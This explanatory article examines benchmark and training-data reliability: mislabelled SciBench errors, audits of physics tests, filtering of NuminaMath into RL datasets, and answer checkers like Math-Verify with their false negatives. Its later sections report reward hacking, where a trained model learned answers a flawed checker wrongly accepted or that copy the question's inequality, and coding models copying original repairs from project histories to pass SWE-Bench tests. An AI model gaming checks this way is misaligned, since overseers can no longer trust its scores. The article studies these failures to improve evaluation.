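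Several of these skills overlap, and one of the examples shown in the paper is mislabelled. The problem asks for the wavelength of an electron travelling at 1% of the speed of light, which is 243 picometres. The model answered 8.09 picometres. GPT-3.5 attributed the error to the use of the relativistic formula for momentum and labelled it a mistake in causal reasoning. But at that speed the relativistic formula changes the result by only 0.005%. The wrong answer came from an arithmetic error that made the momentum thirty times too large.

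SciBench's main finding is that a prompting method may improve one skill and damage another. When GPT-3.5 reasoned step by step, the share of its errors labelled as calculation fell from 29.0% to 13.6%, while the share labelled as causal reasoning rose from 18.3% to 32.2%. Mislabelling could explain part of this change. So could allowing only one label per solution, because a solution with two flaws moves to another category when the model fixes the flaw that was labelled. The drop in calculation errors with Python, from 14.5% to 6.2%, is easier to believe because Python did the arithmetic.

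### Does SciBench still separate models?

Recent SciBench scores are hard to find. The results on the project's own website, SciBench, still include GPT models tested in March 2024. (The site gives yet another best score, 48.96%, perhaps because of that retest.)

The closest substitute is UGPhysics, a set of undergraduate physics problems. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) audited it along with five other physics tests. GPT-5.6-Sol failed 22 of 100 sampled questions at every attempt. Physicists from the relevant fields found that 18 of these had a faulty question or reference answer, that the checker had rejected a correct answer in three more, and that the model was wrong on only one. With the faulty questions removed, three leading models scored between 87.8% and 92.1%, too close to rank on 82 questions. SciBench is at a similar level and has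 similar faults, so it very likely can't rank the best models either.

SciBench could still be useful for small models. Models' scores varied widely on *MatSciBench*, a set of materials science problems, when it appeared in 2025. The paper reports that the best small model reached only 44.88%.

Across all six physics tests, Ansari and colleagues attributed 19 of 308 apparent errors to the model, 194 to the question or reference answer, and 95 to the checker. Some of the corrected scores should be interpreted with care. On the physics questions of Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47.3% (about 96 correct answers out of 202) to 78.7% (about 91 out of 116) because questions were removed. The experts reviewed only questions that the model had failed, so any faulty questions it passed stayed in.

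Ansari and colleagues have a more convincing result on CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems. They could not see the official answers, so their experts worked out their own for 56 of the 70 problems. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% against those answers before anyone had changed a question. Artificial Analysis had reported 32.3% for the same model.

The remaining mistakes often came from answering a slightly different question. In one problem, the model correctly found the numbers 48, 16 and 128 in all four attempts, but then added their reciprocals when the question asked for the sum of the numbers.

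### TheoPhysEval

The hardest calculations of this kind come from working physicists. *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (Chung, Gao and colleagues, February 2025) presented 57 new problems ranging from undergraduate to research level. Models mostly could not solve the research-level ones. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, October 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems, and a typical one would take a world expert about a day or less without AI. GPT-6 Astra got 49 of them right, at an average cost of $2.33 each.

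Most contributors took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed it so that the old answer no longer applied. For example, one paper on black holes works in five dimensions, and the new problem asks for the result in four. A solver has to find or remember the method, adapt the equations and solve them numerically. Two of the weaker models used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged.

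When a problem's natural answer was an expression, Chandra and colleagues supplied values for all the quantities, including irrelevant ones, and asked for a number. Unlike SciBench, they did not tell the model the answer's power of ten. In a problem about axions, which are hypothetical particles, the model must give two rates in scientific notation, including the exponents.

| Model | Right out of 50, with web search | Right out of 50, without |
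|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

All the models could write and run programs. Removing web search made little difference, even though many problems rely on formulas from specialist papers, so the models seem to have memorised much of the literature. The answers were unpublished, so this isn't contamination in the usual sense. But Chandra and colleagues can't rule out leaks, because some contributors had used AI tools on their solutions.

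Astra's score was lower at first because Chandra and colleagues had marked several more of its answers wrong. When they went back to the experts, the errors turned out to be in the experts' solutions. Once the experts corrected these, Astra's answers matched. The matches are unlikely to be luck, since the answers are numbers that can't easily be guessed. But the review would have missed any mistake that Astra shared with an expert.

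Astra missed only one problem, which no other model solved either. The problem shows a curve and asks for a differential equation that produces it. Chandra and colleagues concede that the solution involves some play on the wording.

TheoPhysEval still separates the weaker models clearly, but not the top two. With web search, Astra solved every problem Opus solved and three more. Chance could easily produce a gap that small, and each model had only one run.

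Models have more room to improve on other recent tests. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) introduces 75 problems in quantum field theory, from hard graduate to easy research level. *PHYRD* (2026) has models derive published results and includes 43 further problems in which they work out what follows when the theoretical conditions change. The models' remaining failures on PHYRD include missing arguments as well as algebra errors.

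Calculation tests leave out much of what physicists do. Chandra and colleagues point out that a calculation with a checkable answer comes late in research, after someone has built a theory and found a question worth asking about it. In their experience, which they admit they can't quantify, models are poor at choosing such questions and at switching to an easier one when the first proves too hard. Ansari and colleagues gave AI agents several open problems in theoretical physics, and the agents did not fully solve any of them.

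## How did NuminaMath become training data?

GPQA and SciBench each have fewer than a thousand questions, because people had to write or choose every one. Reinforcement learning needs far more, so many developers have turned to school and competition mathematics. In 2024, a group called Numina released NuminaMath, a collection of about 860,000 problems with worked solutions, intending a language model to learn by imitating the solutions. Reinforcement learning needs only the question and a short answer, but that answer has to be right. Developers have discarded much of NuminaMath and similar collections to get answers they can rely on.

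### GSM8K and MATH

Before NuminaMath, researchers relied mostly on two much smaller sets, GSM8K and MATH. In one GSM8K problem, a woman eats some of the eggs her ducks lay, bakes with others and sells the rest, and the model has to work out how much she earns. *Self-Aligned Reward* (Han, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) uses the usual GSM8K split of 7,473 problems for training and 1,319 for testing.

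According to *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022), MATH has 12,500 problems from school competitions, 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. A later split moves 4,500 of the test problems into training and leaves 500 for testing. Even then, the two sets together have fewer than 20,000 training problems. As a result, according to *Big-Math* (Albalak, Phung and colleagues, 2025), researchers had to choose between a small human-written set and a large one of doubtful quality.

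### From an exam paper to a worked solution

Numina took most of its material from exam paper PDFs and online forums. Hugging Face's *How NuminaMath Won the 1st AIMO Progress Prize* lists five processing steps. Suppose question 12 on a scanned Chinese exam paper gives the first term of an arithmetic sequence as 3 and the fourth as 12, and asks for the sum of the first ten terms. The answer section at the back has only "d = 3, S = 165".

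1. Text-recognition software turns the scanned pages into text.
2. The text is split into pairs, so that question 12 meets answer 12.
3. Both parts go into English.
4. The terse solution becomes a step-by-step one: the terms rise by 9 over three steps, so by 3 each time; the tenth term is 30; the average term is 16.5; ten of them make 165.
5. The final answer goes into a standard format, a LaTeX command that draws a box around 165 and lets a program find it.

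Every step can introduce an error. The software may read a 3 as an 8, or question 12 may be paired with the answer to question 13. The fourth step can then hide the error by producing a fluent argument for the wrong answer.

Forum posts have a different weakness in that anyone can write one. Numina used the Art of Problem Solving (AoPS), a website where students discuss competition problems. According to Albalak and colleagues, Numina kept problems with plenty of mathematical notation and at least one boxed answer or end-of-proof symbol. *Omni-MATH* (2024) later adopted a similar rule, on the assumption that such posts are more likely to be right. That is plausible, but a boxed answer can still be wrong.

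Most of the counts below come from Albalak and colleagues. The figure for model-written variations is what remains of the 860,000.

| Source | Problems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese school exams | 276,554 | 32.2% |
| Model-written variations on MATH and competition problems | about 230,000 | 26.8% |
| Orca-Math, model-written school word problems | 153,314 | 17.8% |
| Olympiads | 150,563 | 17.5% |
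| AoPS forum | 30,192 | 3.5% |
| GSM8K and MATH training sets | about 15,000 | 1.7% |
| AMC and AIME, American competitions | 4,070 | 0.5% |

Only a little over a fifth of NuminaMath comes directly from competitions or the forum, though Numina describes the collection as competition problems. Language models wrote about 45% of it. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) gives the same mixture of sources.

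### Copying solutions to win a prize

Numina's immediate goal was to win the first Progress Prize of the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO), a competition for openly available models. Entrants submitted a program that had up to nine hours on modest hardware to solve 50 unseen problems, each with a whole-number answer.

Numina and Hugging Face started with a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeekMath model and trained it by imitation, which makes each word of a given solution more probable. The model makes no attempts of its own during this training, and there is no checker.

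The first stage of training used several hundred thousand worked solutions. The resulting model solved at most 8 of the 50 problems on the competition's public leaderboard, even with a majority vote over 32 attempts. Training on solutions each written as a single Python program raised the best score to 16.

The team then built a set of solutions that alternate between explanation and code. They chose about 60,000 problems with numerical answers and had GPT-4 write each solution, run its code and continue from the output. They discarded solutions whose final answer did not match the stored one, and ran this process three times. The stored answers were thus already used as a filter, but not yet as a reward. On MATH, the model scored 56.3% after the first stage and 68.2% after the second.

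In the competition, the final model attempted each problem 48 times, with up to four rounds of code per attempt, and submitted the most common answer. It solved 29 of the 50 private problems and won. In ANP's press release *First AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize Won By Team Numina*, the team called the dataset a key factor in its success. The code seems to have mattered at least as much, since a model trained on worked solutions alone had scored only 8 on the leaderboard.

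The team also tried reinforcement learning, with rewards for writing code and for reaching the right answer. The reward rose during training, but performance did not improve significantly. Generating the attempts was also slow, so the team gave up. This is weak evidence against the method, because the team was working to a deadline and had started from a version of DeepSeekMath that DeepSeek had already trained with reinforcement learning.

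A simpler method did somewhat better. The team sampled four solutions per problem, marked each one right or wrong against the stored answer, and trained the model once on those marks. This raised scores by a few percentage points on the team's own tests, but they ran out of time to apply it to the winning model.

### What reinforcement learning needs instead

If the processing had changed the answer to the sequence problem from 165 to 156, imitation training would include one flawed text among hundreds of thousands. In reinforcement learning, the checker would reject every correct attempt. If one attempt in eight reached 156 by mistake, GRPO would give it an advantage of +2.65, the largest in the earlier table.

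Difficulty also matters more in GRPO. A model can still learn how to set out its work from a clear solution to an easy problem, but a problem it always solves gives no signal in GRPO. The original NuminaMath also had no separate field for answers, so Albalak and colleagues had to search each solution for a boxed expression. They dropped every problem whose solution didn't have exactly one.

According to Numina's list of changes, the second version of the dataset, NuminaMath 1.5, added metadata and olympiad problems that people had verified. The metadata mark the final answer and the type of question, so a developer can select problems with short answers and leave out proofs. *Confucius3-Math* (2025) counts 896,215 problems in NuminaMath 1.5, or 82% of the open-source problems collected for that model. A related Numina collection on Hugging Face has separate columns for the answer, the question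 type, and whether the problem and its solution are valid.

### Four filtered collections

Big-Math starts from most of NuminaMath, plus MATH and two smaller competition sets. In *AIMO-2 Winning Solution*, Moshkov, Hanley and colleagues (2025) went back to the AoPS forum to build OpenMathReasoning. Their model won the second Progress Prize with a score of 34 out of 50. *DeepMath-103K* (He, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combines NuminaMath with questions from Math StackExchange, a question-and-answer site with more university-level material. OpenR1-Math, from the Open-R1 project to reproduce DeepSeek-R1 openly, draws on NuminaMath 1.5.

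| Collection | Source material | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Math | NuminaMath, MATH, HARP, Omni-MATH | 643,374 | 251,122 |
| OpenMathReasoning | AoPS discussions | 620,000 | 540,000 |
| DeepMath-103K | Math StackExchange, NuminaMath | 2,869,000 | 103,000 |
| OpenR1-Math | NuminaMath 1.5 | about 896,000 | about 94,000 |

The last figure is the size of the version that He and colleagues examined. DeepMath's total includes 8,000 easier problems from another set.

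### Guessable questions and proofs

Albalak and colleagues removed 117,018 multiple-choice problems, the largest category they cut. More than 80% of these came from Chinese school exams. They also removed 87,984 multi-part questions because there is no settled way to reward a partly correct answer.

Albalak and colleagues recovered some of the multiple-choice questions by having Llama-3.1-405B rewrite them without their options. This is easy for a question like "Which of these is the sum of the first ten terms?" but impossible for one like "Which of these statements is false?" Of the rewrites, 88,983 passed the model's own checks. The team then dropped those that neither of two models ever solved and those that the smaller model always solved. The remaining filters left 47,010. Without the rewrites, the dataset would have almost no problems from American competitions, since only 78 of their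 4,070 problems survived in their original form.

Filtering also changed the mix of problems. About 54% of Orca-Math's model-written school problems passed, compared with 22% of the olympiad problems, so the Orca-Math problems make up a third of Big-Math. Word problems with one numerical answer pass this kind of filter easily, whether or not they are useful for training.

Proof problems are the other large group lost. Big-Math's filter for proofs matched 40,509 problems, including a fifth of the olympiad problems. Moshkov and colleagues converted proofs into questions with answers instead of discarding them, and these questions make up 260,000 of their 540,000 problems.

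The problem "Prove that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every whole number n" might be converted into a question asking for the largest number that always divides n³ − n. A model can try n = 2 and n = 3, get 6 and 24, and answer 6. This still requires some mathematics, but not the proof that the original problem asked for.

### Duplicates and test questions

Large collections often contain the same problems. He et al. compared six training sets, counting two problems as the same if their numerical representations were almost identical. About 50,000 of the 94,000 problems in OpenR1-Math also appeared in other sets, as did 97% of those in ORZ-129K. For DeepMath-103K the share was only about 20%, because it drew on Math StackExchange. Combining several well-known sets therefore adds far fewer new problems than their sizes suggest.

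Overlap with tests is more serious. He et al. compared each raw question with the five most similar test problems and used a language model to check whether any was the same question or a paraphrase. They found matches for 90% of the AIME 2024 problems, 76.6% of the 500-problem MATH test and 5% of GPQA.

These rates probably overstate how much of a test a model could have memorised. One of the published matches pairs a question about the number of routes through a 20-by-20 grid with an AIME problem about paths through an 8-by-8 grid that turn exactly four times. Someone who knew the answer to the first would still have to solve the second. If many of the matches are like this one, 90% is too high an estimate. Removing such loose matches from a training set still does little harm, since millions of other questions remain.

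Albalak and colleagues used exact text matching and found little overlap with the two tests they checked. This method misses paraphrases, so the actual overlap may be higher.

### Choosing by difficulty

Llama-3.1-8B's attempts at the Big-Math problems also show how hard the problems are. The model solved 28.6% of them in more than 80% of its attempts and 36.5% in less than 20%. Albalak and colleagues recommend that developers of strong models keep only the harder problems.

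He et al. asked GPT-4o to rate each problem's difficulty six times on a scale from Art of Problem Solving (AoPS), and kept those with an average rating of at least 5. Training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the full filtered collection raised its average score on mathematics tests from 21.2% to 52.5%. Without the difficulty filter, it reached 49.1%, so most of the gain did not depend on the filter, at least for a small model.

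Later models need much stricter selection. *PaCoRe* (2026) started with 695,000 problems from open-source sets and kept about 700 for the first stage of training and 500 for the second. The rest of its mathematics data came from competition archives and generated arithmetic problems.

### How often is the stored answer wrong?

Measuring the error rate reliably would require mathematicians to work through a random sample of problems. Albalak and colleagues considered checking every answer by hand infeasible. They and the other teams relied on whether models' answers agreed with the stored answer, which catches many errors but does not measure how many there were.

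For most sources, Big-Math keeps a problem if Llama-3.1-8B matches the stored answer at least once in 64 attempts, or if a much larger Llama model does so at least once in five to eight. DeepMath's rule is stricter, requiring three solutions by DeepSeek-R1 to reach the same answer, which must also match the original solution if there is one.

If a model gives the stored answer with probability p on each attempt, the chance that a problem passes is

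$$1-(1-p)^{64} \quad \text{(one match in 64)}, \qquad p^3 \quad \text{(three out of three)}$$

If a hard problem has a correct stored answer that the model finds 5% of the time, the lenient rule keeps the problem 96% of the time. But it is just as likely to keep a problem with a wrong stored answer that the model reaches by mistake 5% of the time. The strict rule would keep that faulty problem only about one time in 8,000, but it would also discard 78% of the sound problems that the model solves 60% of the time. Requiring stricter agreement therefore leaves a larger share of problems that existing models can already solve.

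OpenMathReasoning depends on models even more. Moshkov and colleagues extracted an answer from the forum for only 190,000 of their 540,000 problems. For the other 350,000, including all the converted proofs, the reference answer is the most common answer among the models' own solutions. They discarded 2 million of 5.2 million solutions (38%) for not matching the expected answer. Some of those mismatches were the models' mistakes, so 38% is not the error rate of the reference answers.

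Selecting hard problems also concentrates the wrong answers, as in Humanity's Last Exam. If 3% of Big-Math's answers were wrong, and all of them were for the 91,647 problems that the small model solves less than 20% of the time, about 8% of the answers in that group would be wrong.

### NuminaMath-LEAN

A problem in Lean needs a formal statement instead of a short answer, and NuminaMath-LEAN has about 104,000 such statements. A model wrote 80.7% of them, and 64% have no proof.

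The missing proofs matter little for reinforcement learning because the model has to write its own. The main risk, as with any Lean task, is a faulty statement. If the formal version of the sequence problem gave the sum as 156 instead of 165, it would be false, and every attempt to prove it would get a reward of 0, which wastes computing time but doesn't reinforce a mistake.

Contradictory assumptions are worse. Suppose the translation stated that the sequence starts at 3 and rises by 3 each time, but also that its fourth term is 13. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean would accept a short proof that has nothing to do with the sum, and training would reinforce that proof.

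The closest figure to a measured error rate is for another collection, Lean Workbook. Breen, Del Tredici and colleagues (2026) note in *Ax-Prover* that Lean Workbook's makers reported 93.5% of its 57,000 model-written statements to be accurate after filtering. That would leave about 3,700 inaccurate statements, and later studies still found errors of meaning in a nontrivial share.

Others have translated NuminaMath on a larger scale. *Autoformalizer with Tool Feedback* (2025) produced 752,553 formal statements from version 1.5, all of which passed checks for syntax and consistency with the original problem. *KELPS* (2025) selected about 100,000 problems that its formal vocabulary could express, narrowed them to 70,000 by removing those that relied on figures or were otherwise unsuitable, and translated 50,000 after seven rounds.

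Breen and colleagues used NuminaMath-LEAN to test their system, not to train it. This suits the system, which relies on general-purpose models and needs no special training in Lean. The same score would be weaker evidence of ability for a model trained on NuminaMath, because it may have already seen the problems in ordinary language.

### Which mathematics gets left out

The filters tend to keep problems with one short answer. Han and colleagues filtered more strictly than most, keeping only questions without plots or links whose answer is a single whole number or fraction. Filters commonly remove problems with diagrams, which excludes much of geometry, as well as proofs and questions in several parts. They also remove problems such as "find an example of a function with these properties", because many different answers are right and most would be marked wrong when compared with a single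 stored answer.

*MathNet* (Wen, Zainal and colleagues, 2026) kept much of this material. It contains 30,676 olympiad problems from official booklets published by 47 countries, in 17 languages, with diagrams and expert solutions. Each problem and solution pair had to pass a text comparison, a GPT-4.1 check and a human check. These checks show that the text matches the booklet, and an official booklet is a better guarantee of the mathematics than a forum post. But many of the problems ask for proofs, so most of the collection is harder to use with a simple answer checker.

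### What developers use in 2026

The original NuminaMath is still used, mainly as text for models to learn from. *OctoLong* (August 2026) included 433,437 of its problems and solutions in a training mix, along with 99,361 items from Nemotron-Math-Proofs, a newer collection of formal and ordinary-language proofs. *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (2026) used NuminaMath and OpenMathReasoning for imitation training.

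Imitation can also work with a small selection. *s1* (2025) drew 30,660 of its initial 59,000 questions from NuminaMath, then kept only 1,000 for the set it released. For reinforcement learning, developers can choose from filtered sets such as Big-Math and DeepMath-103K, but *PaCoRe*'s selection suggests that few of the older public problems are still useful for training a strong model.

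## How does a program decide that an answer is right?

Even a correct reference answer is useful only if the checker can recognise it in whatever the model writes. Take the question "What is the chance of not rolling a six with one fair die?", which has the reference answer 5/6. A typical checker for short answers works in four steps:

1. It finds the final answer in the response, often inside a LaTeX box.
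2. It normalises the answer by removing differences that don't matter, such as extra spaces or formatting commands.
3. It compares the result with 5/6 as text, as a number or as an algebraic expression.
4. It returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

The first step, extracting the answer, can go wrong. Suppose the model writes "The chance is 5/6, because 5 of the 6 faces are safe." A checker that takes the last number in the response will extract 6 and reject a correct answer.

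If the program does extract the whole answer, the verdict still depends on the type of comparison:

| Model's answer | Same text | Exactly equal in algebra | Within 0.1% | Within 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5/6 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 1 − 1/6 | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 0.833 | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| 4/5 (wrong) | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The decimal is rounded, so an exact comparison rejects it, although most teachers would accept it here. The last answer is wrong but only 4% too low, so a tolerance as wide as SciBench's accepts it.

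### Math-Verify

Developers rarely write these rules from scratch, and many use Math-Verify, a free checker from Hugging Face. It searches a response with a series of patterns, from the most specific to the most general, and tries the matches starting from the end of the response. It keeps the first one that it can convert into an expression in SymPy, a Python library for algebra. It also turns 10 cm into 10 and 10% into 0.1, and repairs some badly written LaTeX.

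Math-Verify then compares the two answers, starting with the simplest tests. It checks whether the text is identical, then whether the answers have the same structure (a + b and b + a count as the same). For numerical answers, it compares the values to a chosen precision or checks whether their difference simplifies to zero. It has separate rules for sets, intervals and matrices.

Swapping the reference answer and the model's answer can change the verdict. For example, the checker accepts the interval (1, 2) when the reference is the inequality 1 < x < 2, but rejects the inequality when the reference is the interval. This is deliberate, because many questions ask the model to solve an inequality, and a model in training could otherwise learn to copy the question and collect the reward. Hugging Face also recommends turning off some of the LaTeX repairs when the checker supplies a reward, so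 that the model has to write valid LaTeX.

In February 2025, Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* showed how much a poor checker can distort a ranking. The company's public leaderboard included 1,324 hard problems from MATH. The old checker gave credit only for answers written in the form "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." It also read the equation 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 as the number 0, and treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different.

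Hugging Face rescored all 3,751 models with Math-Verify. The average model got credit for 61 more problems, which raised its score by 4.66 percentage points, but the gains varied widely. DeepSeek's models almost tripled their scores because they usually put their answers in a LaTeX box, which the old checker could not read. Some models rose 200 places or more in the overall ranking.

The examples of correct answers that the old checker rejected are better evidence of an improved checker than a higher score is, since a checker that accepted everything would give every model 100%.

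### When the program finds no answer

With multiple-choice questions, the program doesn't have to compare algebraic expressions, but it still has to find the chosen letter in the response. In *The Metanym Game*, Nordfors (2026) gave GPQA Diamond to 12 models in June 2026 as a comparison for a different benchmark. The models had their separate reasoning mode off and could write at most 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) per response.

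Gemini 3.1 Pro got 82 of the 198 questions right. The program could not find an answer in 103 of its responses, largely because the model had reached the token limit before finishing. Of the 95 readable responses, 86% were correct. Nordfors raised the limit to 8,192 tokens and reran only the questions with unreadable responses. Of the 103 new responses, 90 were readable, and 78 of those were correct.

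| Output limit and scoring rule | Right answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 tokens, unreadable responses count as wrong | 82 of 198 | 41.4% |
| 8,192 tokens, only an explicit final answer counts | 153 of 198 | 77.3% |
| 8,192 tokens, unreadable responses count as wrong | 160 of 198 | 80.8% |
| 8,192 tokens, unreadable responses left out | 160 of 185 | 86.5% |

The first score barely reflects the model's knowledge of science. Even the other scores differ by nine points, far more than the gaps between leading models on GPQA. In training, a tight limit would also reward the model for being brief as well as for being right, because a response that gets cut off earns 0 however good its working is.

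### How often rules reject right answers

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured the errors of three rule-based checkers, including Math-Verify, on four mathematics training sets. The standard was GPT-4o's judgment, which agreed closely with human judgment on 1,000 examples. When the checkers accepted an answer, it was right more than 99% of the time. But they rejected 14% of right answers on average, and 22% on the hardest set.

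Some of these rejections, called false negatives, come from differences a person would hardly notice, such as "3 hours" instead of "180 minutes". A rule could handle that example, but no list of rules could cover every case. The problem was worse for stronger models, because they solve problems with more complicated answers. It was also much worse outside mathematics, where Math-Verify recognised only 47% of the right answers to a set of general science questions.

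In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) checked whether rejected answers were actually wrong. They had a small DeepSeek reasoning model answer each problem in Big-Math four times, and collected 226,000 answers that a rule-based checker called Prime Verifier had marked wrong. Two language models both classified 87,000 of these, or 38.5%, as right. A manual check of 200 of those 87,000 found one mistake.

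The summary of *TinyV* wrongly says that 38% of all responses were right answers that the checker rejected. There were 87,000 such answers among four responses to each of about 250,000 problems, which is closer to 9%. They make up at least 10% of the right answers, roughly in line with Huang and colleagues' 14%. Words in the answer were the most common cause of these errors, followed by formatting and differences in notation. The problem was worst for the Chinese school exams that supplied much of NuminaMath, where more than half of the rejected answers were right.

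### Using a model as the checker

A checker model reads the reference answer and the model's answer, often along with the question, and decides whether they match. It can match 180 minutes to 3 hours without anyone writing a rule for that conversion. But it takes more computation than a rule-based checker, its mistakes are harder to predict, and it can be made to accept an empty answer.

Both teams therefore used a hybrid, in which rules check every answer first and a model checks only the answers they reject. Clear matches are accepted without running the model, which saves time. Xu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to do this checking and report that it added only 6% to the resources needed for training. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, a general-purpose model of the same size added about 26% to training time.

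Small checker models make many mistakes on these leftover cases. The general-purpose model recovered 49% of the right answers that Math-Verify had rejected, averaged over the four sets, and 68% of the answers it accepted were right. The best specialised model that Huang and colleagues tested recovered 86%, and 90% of the answers it accepted were right.

### What checking errors do to the reward

Let a be the false-positive rate, the chance that a checker accepts a wrong answer, and b the false-negative rate, the chance that it rejects a right one. A right answer then earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a. The difference between them is

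$$(1 - b) - a = 1 - a - b$$

If a checker accepts a wrong answer with probability a = 0.02 and rejects a right one with probability b = 0.15, right answers get an average reward of 0.85 and wrong ones get 0.02, a difference of 0.83. The difference would be 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that accepted answers at random.

If the errors are random, training still favours right answers whenever the difference is positive, but it progresses more slowly. Suppose a quarter of the answers in a large group are right. With the error rates above, GRPO's average advantage shrinks from +1.73 to about +1.49 for right answers and from −0.58 to about −0.50 for wrong ones, so the training signal is about 14% weaker.

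Rejecting right answers does more harm on hard questions. If a model succeeds one time in 20, rejecting 15% of its right answers raises the share of groups of eight that give no signal from 66% to 71%. False positives do more damage here, because the checker has so many wrong answers it could accept by mistake. At a false-positive rate of 2%, about 31% of the accepted answers would be wrong. If the model succeeded only one time in 100, the figure would be 70%. If these mistakes were random, they would be scattered over many different wrong answers, so training would not push steadily towards any one of them.

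Systematic errors do push training in one direction. Suppose that 2% of wrong answers repeat the inequality in the question, and the checker always accepts them. The average false-positive rate is the same 2%, but such an answer earns the full reward every time and is easier to produce than a solution. Training therefore makes these answers more common, which raises the false-positive rate.

Systematic false negatives can also affect what a model learns, sometimes harmlessly. If the reference answer is 5/6, a checker that compares only text always rejects 0.833, so the model learns to write fractions. False negatives do more harm when the checker can't parse any form of a difficult answer, because the model then gets no reward for solving that kind of problem.

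### What happened in training

Xu and colleagues saw the expected loss of signal when they trained two Qwen models with a rule-based checker. Early in training, the checker found no correct answer among the eight responses to about half of the questions. According to the reviewing models, the true share was 35%, so the checker had rejected every correct response to about 15% of the questions. False negatives remained common throughout training, at about 20% of responses, so the models did not simply learn to write answers in a form the checker accepted.

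Adding the checker model raised the general-purpose Qwen model's average score on four tests from 51.8% to 54.5%. Almost all of this gain came from one test, which Xu and colleagues had built from questions with hard-to-check answers, where the score rose from 58.6% to 68.7%. On the other three tests, the average rose by 0.2 points, though a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics gained 1.6. The training questions also favoured the new checker, because the team had chosen ones on which the rules had failed.

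Huang and colleagues found a broader gain with more ordinary training questions from the DeepScaleR set. A Qwen model of the same size averaged 55.0% on six mathematics tests after training with Math-Verify and 57.3% with the hybrid, and it improved on all six. However, *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports little difference between the two kinds of checker on DeepScaleR, where most answers are numbers or simple expressions, but a large difference on a set with more complex answers. Checker models therefore probably matter most where answers are hard to compare, and a two-point gain on simple answers is not reliable.

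Huang and colleagues also give the clearest example of systematic errors. They trained the small general-purpose model further as a checker, which made it more accurate on a fixed sample of answers. But it was a worse source of rewards, and the model trained with it reached only 55.6%. After about 450 training steps, the reward rose sharply, while GPT-4o's assessment of the same responses then fell steeply. The model had learned to give answers that the checker wrongly accepted, a case of reward hacking.

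A checker's accuracy on a fixed sample thus poorly predicts how it will behave in training, because training changes the answers it has to check. Another checker model, xVerify, judges answers without writing any reasoning first. Its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training.

These experiments are consistent with the arithmetic, but they don't separate random errors from systematic ones, because each team replaced one real checker with another. The arithmetic must also be incomplete, since some models have improved even when the rewards were random.

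### Tests that reject working code

The tests that check code can accept wrong code and reject correct code. Each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified describes a fault in a real Python project, and the model's fix has to pass tests that the model can't see. Three software engineers reviewed each task before OpenAI released the set in 2024.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

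- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on details that a correct repair did not need. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task never mentions, so a working repair with a different function name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from an update that had fixed three.
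- The other 5.1% had various other problems.

That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the whole set, even if every unreviewed task is sound. A model that failed all of them could score at most about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. But models passed some of them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one case, its reasoning showed that it remembered a required parameter name from the project's release notes, so passing a task with a faulty test may be better evidence of memory than of skill.

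OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro. Later that year, it also audited SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the set's 731 public tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation.

The audit began with an automated filter that flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each one by running tests and reading the project's code, and a researcher made the final decision, classing 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the set. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their verdicts put the number at 249, or 34.1% of the set. Tasks the filter did not flag did not get this closer review, so the true share could be higher.

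Most of the faults cause false negatives. The tests are too strict, or the description leaves out a requirement or misleads the model. But some tests cover too little and let incomplete repairs pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents found it in only 4.1%.

The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, solving every sound task would give a score of only 70%, so at least 10 points of the top score must have come from broken tasks, through weak tests, lucky guesses or knowledge of the original repair. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis had earlier stopped using the test in its rankings because some models were copying the original repairs from the projects' records of past changes.

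### Finding faulty questions from the pattern of answers

Reviews like OpenAI's are expensive, so it helps to know which questions to check. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, search for suspect questions using only a table of which models got which questions right. They start from the usual practice of summarizing a model by its average score. This is justified only if the questions all measure one underlying ability, in which case a model that gets one question right should be more likely to get any other right too.

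Suppose five models score 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 50% on a test. The correct answer to one question is 4. The two best models write "$4.00", which the checker rejects, and the other three write "4". The correlation between success on this question and the overall score is −0.87. A sound question should have a positive correlation, so this one is worth checking.

Truong and colleagues use this correlation and two related measures. One is the question's average correlation with every other question, adjusted because results are only right or wrong. The other adds up how strongly results on the question vary together with results on the rest, and compares the total with what chance would produce. They treat a question as suspect if any of the three measures is negative.

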